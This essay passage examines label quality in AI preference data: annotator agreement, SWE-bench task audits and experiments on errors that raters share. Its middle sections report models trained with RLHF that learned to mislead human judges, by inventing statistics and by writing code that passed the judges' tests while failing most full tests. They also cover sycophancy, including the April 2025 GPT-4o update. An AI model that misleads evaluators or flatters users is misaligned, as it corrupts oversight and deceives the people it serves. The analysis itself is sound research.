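In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated how well 900 chatbot answers supported people's control over their own decisions. Each answer got about five ratings. Agreement between one rater and the average of the others was 0.32 on a scale similar to kappa's. Agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the average human rating was 0.58. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they inspected cases where it and the crowdworkers differed, perhaps because the workers lacked knowledge or time. But the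 researchers had also designed the scoring system, so their judgement was not independent.

### One label or several

Stiennon and colleagues usually had each comparison labelled only once, because that let them collect more comparisons for the same effort. About 10 to 20 per cent of each annotator's work came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to measure agreement and give feedback.

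Where three people had labelled the same comparison, taking the most common choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Independent chance errors would produce a similar rise. If every annotator and researcher independently picked the better summary 83 per cent of the time, any two of them would agree 72 per cent of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), and a majority of three annotators would agree with a researcher 78 per cent of the time.

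In this calculation, though, "better" only means the summary that most of these people favour, whatever tastes they share.

A single label per comparison can be a sensible choice for training, because a model that learns from thousands of comparisons can average out many of the mistakes a second label would reveal. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not improve the reward model, and that leaving out labels given with low confidence made it worse.

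Test sets often get several labels per item, and their makers may drop the items on which annotators disagree. For part of its evaluation, *RMB* used a "golden set" of only those comparisons on which all three annotators agreed. These are probably easier than the rest, and unanimous annotators can all be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 items of uneven difficulty, dropping the 648 disagreements would leave 9,352 items, of which 676 would have the wrong label. The error rate would fall from 10 to about 7 per cent, while the agreement rate would rise to 100 per cent.

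Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had two people score each of a large number of answers in Korean from 1 to 5. The scores were identical or one point apart in 84 per cent of cases, though two people choosing scores at random would be that close 52 per cent of the time. The researchers averaged these scores and dropped the answers with larger differences. Disagreements of more than two points resemble keying errors, in that the researchers often found signs of carelessness, such as an annotator who gave many answers the same score very quickly or took over 1,000 seconds on one.

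### Disagreements without a mistake

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreements in two datasets. MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs with four labels each, and HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 with three to five. The published version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, but the researchers obtained the individual labels and restored those pairs.

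"Diverging Preferences" classed a pair of answers as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which penalises opposite choices more than near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and listed ten causes. Six appear here, with the percentage of diverging pairs each affected. A pair could have several causes.

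| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20 | 32 |
| Request open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

The other four causes concern chatbots that refuse a request, and were much rarer in HelpSteer2.

In one prompt, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other 53, and annotators can reasonably differ over which is more useful. In another prompt, the user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer describes the program's strengths in the first person, while the other prints a command prompt, ready for input. The prompt does not settle whether the user wants a description or wants to type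 commands, so an annotator's choice will depend on which they assume.

A keypunch operator could usually settle a mismatch by checking the form, but when two annotators disagree about the necklace answers, neither may have made a mistake. A developer who asks a third person to decide is recording that person's opinion as a correction.

That affects what the reward model learns. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 using scores combined across annotators. Where annotators agreed on a preference, the model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. Where annotators had strongly favoured opposite answers, the scores still differed by 1.34 points. Other reward models showed the same problem, even when the researchers trained them on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at telling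 disputed pairs from agreed ones.

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The percentages are approximate, since three of the researchers classified the same examples and their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6. But even if half of the "taste" cases were mistakes, treating every disagreement as an error would still be wrong.

The last row of the table comes closest to the keypunch case. It covers pairs in which one of the chatbot's answers contained a false statement or a similar fault, and some annotators either missed it or did not think it mattered. These pairs make up 14 per cent of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, or between 5 and 6 per cent of all pairs in each dataset. Zhang and colleagues looked for causes only where annotators disagreed, so these figures leave out every false statement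 that all the annotators missed.

Likewise, disagreements between annotators show how their individual tastes in answer length differ, but not how far annotators as a group lean towards long answers.

### Instructions that raise agreement

To increase agreement, a team has to know what causes the disagreements. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These can look the same in the finished labels, but they call for different remedies. More careful annotators will make fewer errors, for example, but care doesn't help when a photograph doesn't show what they're asked to label.

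Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench* to test reward models that judge answers about images. They hired experts at $250 an hour. For general questions, three experts judged whether each of two answers was correct and which was better. In pilot rounds, some experts raised points that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

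The researchers therefore told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. All three annotators then agreed on 75 per cent of correctness judgements, up from 61 per cent. For comparisons between two answers, the share without disagreement rose from 63 to 75 per cent.

When three people answer yes or no and are not unanimous, two of them still agree. Counting these pairs, the average agreement between two annotators rose from 74 to 83 per cent. If every question has one right answer, the annotators' average accuracy could have been at most 87 per cent before the new instruction and 92 per cent after it. The instruction raised this maximum, but the annotators may not have become more accurate.

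Suppose two annotators call an answer correct and the third objects. Under the new instruction, the third drops the objection. The unanimity rate rises, but the majority label stays the same, and so does the dataset's accuracy. This does no harm if the objection was about the liquid on the garage floor, but if the third annotator had noticed a real error and decided it was not major enough to report, the team loses its only warning. In the death certificate study, a split vote often meant that the majority code was wrong.

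The instruction may also have improved some labels. An answer that says only "this is a photo of a person" contains no false statement, so annotators could have disagreed about whether to call it correct. Once annotators are told to count a major omission as a fault, more of them will reject it. But they are then answering a different question. To tell whether accuracy rose, the researchers would have needed reference answers to the new question, and labels for the same items under both sets of instructions.

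Yasunaga and colleagues used the majority's judgment of correctness and left out comparisons where all three annotators differed or most of them saw no clear winner. This made scoring clearer, but the test results show little about how a reward model handles close calls.

### A test that three developers had checked

SWE-bench Verified is used to test AI models, not to train them. Each of its 500 tasks describes a problem in a real program, which the model has to fix. Automatic tests that the model can't see then check whether the fix works. A faulty test therefore distorts the measure of a model's ability but does not directly affect what the model learns.

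OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks chosen at random from an older collection. Three developers labelled each task separately. They graded two possible faults from 0 to 3: a description that was too vague and tests that would reject valid repairs. A grade of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use.

OpenAI kept the most severe of the three grades rather than taking a majority vote, so one developer could remove a task that the other two had passed. The screening removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI expected that some of these were sound, but accepted the loss to have more confidence in the rest. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining tasks were flawed, mainly because three people had checked each one.

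OpenAI's February 2026 audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. In 26, the tests checked for features not mentioned in the task description. The other seven had various faults.

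One test, for example, tried to load a function called "get_annotation". The task description did not mention that name, so a model could write a working fix and still fail the test because it gave the function a different name.

OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them. Faulty tests can cause such failures, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole set of 500. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16.4 per cent of the set, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

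All three developers must have passed each of those 82 tasks. In some cases they may have noticed the fault but considered it minor, which would mean they applied different standards from the later engineers. In the other cases, all three missed it.

All three developers could have missed the same flaws by coincidence. If each missed two flaws in five at random, all three would miss the same flaw 0.4³ of the time, or about 6 per cent. The screening removed about 1,160 tasks. If all of them were flawed, the developers would have missed about 80 more by chance, close to the number the audit found. So the audit does not prove that the developers tended to miss the same kinds of flaw. They may have, since they all trained on examples labelled by the same team, and many were new to the programs they were judging. OpenAI released the individual labels, so researchers could measure how often one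 developer flagged a task that another passed.

Selecting tasks by o3's failures worked well for finding tests that were too strict, but it would be less useful for finding tests that were too lenient, because a model passes those easily. A later audit of a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, found many of both kinds. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and then checked it with an automatic filter that flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the AI system's analysis. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1 per cent of the whole set, to be broken. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. For 9.4 per cent of the set, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.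 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

### When experts disagree

Experts do not always agree either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When two researchers both ranked a pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

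The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. If two partners merely talked each other into the same opinion, this would not by itself raise the agreement rate. The results, in per cent, depended on how confident the person was:

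| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

Overall, discussion did not make people agree more with outsiders. It seemed to help where they felt strongly confident, with agreement rising from 59 to 68 per cent, but those figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the rise could easily be chance. The summary project's 95 per cent agreement after discussion was between people who had talked to each other, which is much easier to reach than agreement with outsiders.

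An AI model classified the main causes of 129 disagreements, using recordings of the discussions. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, a mistake that a second look can correct. In 9 per cent, somebody did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In those cases at least one person may be wrong, but nobody can tell who until someone does the experiment. In 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility, which no experiment would settle.

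For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. They call this figure the accuracy of human experts and the confident researcher's choices "gold labels", but the figure measures agreement with one person's opinion. The best AI model matched those opinions 60 per cent of the time. If the researchers shared a mistaken belief about which methods work, a model that predicted the methods' results more accurately would score lower for it.

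## Experiments on errors that raters share

If the ten safety researchers did share a mistaken belief, ten more people with the same training might only repeat it. Experimenters can better detect such an error by changing one feature of an answer, such as its tone, and seeing whether people's judgements change, or by asking people to judge answers already known to be right or wrong.

### Confident wording

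In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident a chatbot's answers sounded. They added a hidden instruction to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. In one version they told the model to respond cautiously, as if it did not know the subject, and in another to respond authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The experiment covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

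| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found one | Share of errors missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column assumes that every error the crowdworkers reported was real. If some were false alarms, they missed even more.

The researchers' figures are rough, because 300 answers split among five versions of the instruction leave only about 60 for each. The confident answers may not have contained more errors than the ordinary ones, and for the cautious answers even the gap between crowdworkers and researchers could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find. But chance cannot easily explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

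Duplicate labels would probably have made the confident answers look the most reliable. Two annotators who each report an error in 2.2 per cent of the confident answers must agree on at least 95.6 per cent of them, however many errors they both miss. For the cautious answers, the minimum is 85.8 per cent. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of crowdworkers, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on factual errors at 0.64, on a scale similar to kappa's, and considered that good.

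Factual errors also had little effect on the overall quality scores that a separate group of crowdworkers gave. Refusals to answer lowered those scores far more. Confident answers tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.68), although people may also perceive good answers as more confident.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to win approval, without instructing them to sound persuasive, and then measured the effect on the people judging them.

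In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They judged answers to 250 questions in each task, and did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after training.

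The researchers trained the passage model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for them, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the annotators, who in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

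Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| | Wrong answers one annotator accepted, before → after | Wrong answers two annotators would both accept, at least, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, rewarded for similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 17% → 42% |
| Passages, rewarded by Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 22% → 49% |
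| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 9% → 23% |

The last column is the square of each rate. For two annotators picked at random, this square is the minimum rate of shared errors, because differences in difficulty between items raise that rate.

Most annotators contributed to the increase. In the three experiments, 71, 76 and 90 per cent of them made more errors after the training than before. They used the full three minutes on the passages and slightly longer than before on the programs, so laziness does not explain the increase.

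The passage model had learned to invent statistics that seemed to support its answer, and to argue consistently where the untrained model had contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so annotators relied more on running tests. One of its programs passed every test an annotator wrote, but only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests for that problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but often failed the annotator's first test.

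On the passages, the training also meant that extra annotators' votes would no longer help. If all the wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority of three annotators would have accepted 45 per cent of them before training with the Chatbot Arena reward, slightly fewer than one annotator alone. After training, the majority would accept 79 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for one annotator. Two annotators would also agree more often about whether to accept a wrong answer, 58 per cent of the time instead of 50.

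These models were small even for 2024, and people with more time would have caught more errors, so the percentages do not apply to current chatbots. The direction of the change probably depends more on the reward than on the model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot is called sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear, even when they are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's crowdworkers. An AI model described how the two answers differed on 23 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though no single feature changed an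 answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

They then tested people on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers compared an answer that corrected the user with one that agreed. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they could not look anything up. Most preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The test was hard because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness.

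With five labels per pair, disagreement would have exposed many of these errors, but a majority vote would have kept the ones that most people made.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the Anthropic data and added two other collections. Their objection to much earlier work was that agreeing with a user who is right is no fault. They had an AI model judge whether each user's claim was valid, as well as how far each answer agreed with it. On test examples, its verdicts matched those of people about 92 per cent of the time. For each dataset they took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The results, in percentage points, were:

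| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the Anthropic data, people favoured agreement much more when the user had the facts right than when the user was wrong on a moral or interpersonal question. That weakens the idea that annotators simply like flattery, though it does not contradict Sharma and colleagues, who counted truthfulness as a separate feature. In Chatbot Arena the pattern was reversed, and voters strongly favoured answers that took the user's side when the user was wrong about, say, a quarrel with a friend.

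The annotators for Community Alignment came from five countries and worked on a project about differences in values. Their slight preference for disagreement in the last row could come from who they were, what the project asked of them or which answers they saw. Whatever the reason, a preference that most Chatbot Arena voters share may be uncommon in another pool of raters, who would then be more likely to expose it.

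### Length and formatting

People often choose longer answers with more headings and lists, but such answers may also be better. To separate the effect of these features from that of quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had an AI model rewrite answers, changing only one feature as far as possible. The model padded the answers out, turned them into lists, or added jargon, flattery or vague claims. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers took the majority choice.

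When two answers had roughly the same content, people chose the flattering one only about half the time. Across all five features, adding more of the feature made people slightly less likely to choose an answer, with an average correlation of −0.12.

One sample contained 2,500 pairs of answers from ordinary preference data used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. Annotators probably chose some of these answers for their content, and better answers may happen to contain more lists.

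Even if annotators really did prefer answers with lists 65.5 per cent of the time, this would barely raise their agreement rate. Two annotators with no other reason for their choices would agree 0.655² + 0.345², or about 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random choices. A developer would find the preference much sooner by counting how often answers with lists win, which requires only one label per pair.

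Other recent figures are also small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers averaged about three words longer than rejected ones. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared formatted and plain versions of 30 pairs and chose the formatted one in 57 per cent of their 60 verdicts, well within the range of chance. Four of the five AI judges in the same test preferred formatting more strongly, by 17 to 40 percentage points.

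The French government runs a website like Chatbot Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that, in one set of comparisons there, the winning answer used more bold type, lists and headings in 51.6 per cent of cases and the losing answer did in 40.9 per cent. Stronger models may format their answers more, so this gap does not measure the effect of formatting alone. According to the study, only an experiment with fixed content could isolate that effect.

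### How training strengthens a leaning

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict people's choices, including features that merely tend to accompany good answers. It can then rely on those features more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested AI models on rewritten pairs, and the models preferred the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the padded version 60.1 per cent. Overall, the models went against the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The correlation between a feature and the choice was −0.12 for people but +0.36 for a strong reward model.

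The reward model could therefore be wrong even if the duplicate labels were sound. The annotators may have had good reasons each time they chose an answer with a list, while the reward model learned to favour lists.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a chatbot trained with its English-language reward model used many more headings, lists and bold markers. The paper also suggests that the reward model may have learned from data that favoured longer answers.

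Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with false beliefs. They consider a prompt in which the user states something false, and pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. If their average is above zero, and the reward model can fit the annotators' choices exactly, the reward model will on average score agreeing answers higher. Light training against that reward model then makes the chatbot agree more.

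A small leaning can have a large effect. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in every such pair. The reward model then scores it higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Suppose also that the chatbot agrees with the false belief in 20 per cent of its answers before training. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(0.20/λ), where λ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. The same labels then lead to very different chatbots:

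| Strength of penalty, λ | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

The result also depends on how often the chatbot makes a particular mistake before training, because training has little to amplify if the mistake is very rare. If the chatbot agrees in only 1 per cent of its answers beforehand, a λ of 0.1 raises this to about 7 per cent.

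A reward model can favour correction even when annotators usually prefer agreement, because the average log-odds of choosing agreement also depend on how strong each preference is. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine pairs and −2.94 for the tenth, so the average is below zero and the reward model favours correction.

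Shapira and colleagues wrote false beliefs into factual questions and generated 128 answers to each, half agreeing with the belief and half correcting it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the false belief more often on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the rest.

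Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results at Anthropic. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, the chatbot increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes. Yet when the researchers used the reward model from that training to choose the best of up to 32 answers, two of their measures of sycophancy fell. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preference labels cannot be the only cause.

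Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons annotators might favour answers that agree with the user. Annotators may like answers that seem supportive even when they do not share the user's belief, or they may share it. In the second case, the problem should be worst when annotators write the prompts they then judge, though the researchers did not test this. If this conjecture is right, duplicate labelling would expose part of the error, provided the second annotator neither wrote the prompt nor shared the belief.

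### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said such feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believed that all these changes together had weakened its primary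 reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say what the primary signal was.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users, not from paid annotators labelling the same items twice, so the case doesn't directly test duplicate labelling. But OpenAI also ran a second check that had the same weakness as the first. Before the release, it gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. If users tend to reward answers that agree with them, that tendency would have favoured the update in both training and the trial.

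Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it relied on users' judgement despite the testers' doubts.

### Annotators under strain

Annotators' tastes and beliefs are fairly stable, but their working conditions might also lead them to share an error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain makes annotators favour immediate emotional support, though this is still only a hypothesis. They propose that comparing answers may itself be distressing, or that people may bring strain from other jobs for the same contractor, such as reviewing violent or abusive material. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who do those other jobs, and there is little about people who compare chatbot answers.

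They set out five predictions, a plan for auditing publicly available chatbots, and the minimum effect sizes that would count as support in an initial audit. Auditors would measure how soon an answer offers validation, how strong the validation is, and how much of the answer it takes up before any advice begins.

Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because annotators' ordinary liking for sympathy could produce the same kind of chatbot. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor would need records of what each annotator had been working on before each choice, which outsiders rarely have.

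### When a shared preference is a legitimate taste

Some preferences that raters share need no correction. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote comments giving moral advice so that they engaged more openly with the other person's view but kept the same verdict. For comments originally written by people, the rewriting raised average quality ratings by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale. Readers also said they would be more likely to listen to the new version. If a chatbot learned to phrase its criticism that way, most users would consider it an improvement.

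Experiments on sycophancy give a more complicated picture of what people want. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They may have been quite accurate about what they liked and why.

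People also seem to enjoy flattery only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had a chatbot advise 1,500 participants on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. The ordinary chatbot already favoured whichever option a participant was leaning towards. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

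Whether such preferences are errors depends on the standard used. Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so an annotator who accepted a wrong answer was mistaken, even if the answer was pleasant to read. There is no such key for formatting, and *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the data from the French website, says that many effects of style reflect how people judge rather than annotation errors. *Judging the Judges* defines bias as a preference of AI judges that human readers do not share, so a taste that all the human readers have cannot count as a bias.

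Medical answers show why a developer may need both kinds of standard. In a study by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), *Preferred, Not Safer*, more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 choices between pairs of answers and also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The model that ranked highest by preference failed on harmlessness in 18.0 per cent of ratings. A model near the bottom of the ranking failed in 6.8 per cent, though the two models did not face the same cases. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did.

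In a substantial share of pairs, the clinicians preferred an answer that was no safer, by their own scores, than the one they rejected. They had not necessarily overlooked the dangers, since clarity and completeness are also good reasons to prefer an answer. Two clinicians could agree on such a choice without their preference labels recording the danger.

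## Checks that bring in outside information

To find an error that both annotators made, a developer needs information beyond their two labels, such as the clinicians' separate scores for harmlessness.

### Test items with known answers

For the 1970 Swedish census, the statistical office built a "master set", a collection of answers whose correct codes it already knew. According to Lyberg, such a set can be used to choose coders, identify who needs more training, notice when someone's work gets worse, and find badly defined categories. The office found it most useful for teaching, and coders worked on it for two weeks before starting on the real forms.

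Annotation teams now mix items that an expert has already answered, often called gold questions, into ordinary work. Every annotator can label the same items, so each expert answer can be used to check many people. Teams mostly use the results to judge individuals, but they should also tally them by item to find shared errors. If one annotator in 20 gets an item wrong, that person probably slipped, but if 12 in 20 choose the same answer and it differs from the expert's, either something misled them or the expert was wrong.

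The value of a test item depends largely on where its answer comes from. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations about subjects such as vaccines and housing. For test items, they used excerpts on which a separate group of labellers had agreed most. In the items from one set of conversations, 13 or 14 of 15 people had given the same answer. Such items suit the researchers' purpose, which was to catch people who were not paying attention. But an item would also qualify if 14 of 15 people gave the same wrong answer, and a worker who then answered it correctly would be marked wrong.

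Easy test items can also miss a large change in the labels. When Schroeder and colleagues showed annotators an AI model's suggestions, the annotators' labels moved strongly towards the model's, but the failure rate on the test items, 11.6 per cent overall, did not change significantly.

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to balance test items across the possible answers. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, Ministral-8B, yes-or-no questions about American housing law. The model almost always favoured "Yes", so it was right on every question whose answer was yes and on 0.3 per cent of the others. An unbalanced test containing only questions whose answer was yes would have given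 it a perfect score.

Researchers can also construct an item so that they know the right answer in advance. Franzone and colleagues gave chatbots questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, with ten passages from a legal handbook. In some cases they first removed the passage that contained the answer, along with others on the same topic. The right response was then to say that the passages were insufficient, unless another passage also contained the answer.

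Even a carefully prepared answer key can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions. On one question, all 37 chose the same answer, and it didn't match the key. On six other questions, 36 of them did the same. The paper concludes that the models agreed because the test was flawed. Someone should therefore recheck the key whenever nearly everyone misses an item. Test items also reveal only the kinds of error that the test writers thought to include.

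### Expert checks of agreed labels

A random sample avoids that last problem because nobody has to guess what the errors look like. The developer draws items from the whole dataset, including those the annotators agreed on, and an expert labels them without seeing the earlier answers.

If a share p of the agreed labels are wrong and the expert checks n of them, then

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

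If 1 per cent of agreed labels are wrong, the chance that 300 checks find at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The number of checks needed for that chance is roughly 3 divided by the proportion of agreed labels that are wrong, so about 60 if 5 per cent are wrong and 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a million items as for 10,000.

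Measuring the error rate takes more checks than detecting that errors exist. An expert who finds three errors in a sample of 300 labels can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent. Checking a sample also corrects few errors. If 100 of 10,000 agreed labels are wrong, the expert will find about three of them, and the other 97 will remain unless the developer can trace those three to a cause.

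Using the same 300 checks only on disagreements would find no shared errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a check limited to disagreements. OpenAI's o3-mini disagreed with the human labels on 35 of the records examined, and the humans were wrong on 10 of them. For GPT-4o, the humans were wrong on 13 of 31 disagreements. The paper notes that it is unknown whether the annotators also made mistakes where the models agreed with them.

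Checking a sample of all the work can reveal a high error rate. In the 1970 Swedish census, expert coders recoded a sample of forms after verification and found an error rate of 13.5 per cent for occupation. This rate covers all remaining errors, not only those that two coders shared.

The calculation assumes that the expert recognizes every error. If the expert misses half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 300 labels drops from 95 to 78 per cent. An expert who wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct labels will also report about three errors that do not exist, so somebody should recheck each rejection. The expert may also share the annotators' misunderstandings, as the supervisors in the death certificate study may have done.

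### Pairs that differ in one feature

An expert is less help with matters of taste, where there may be no right answer. A developer can instead write two versions of an answer that differ only in length and ask annotators to choose between them. If length does not affect their choices, they should pick each version about half the time. The longer version should come first in half the pairs, in case annotators tend to favour the answer they read first.

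This check needs only one label per pair, but many pairs to detect a small preference. With 100 pairs, chance can easily move the result by 10 percentage points either way. A developer needs about 800 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that annotators choose the longer version 55 per cent of the time.

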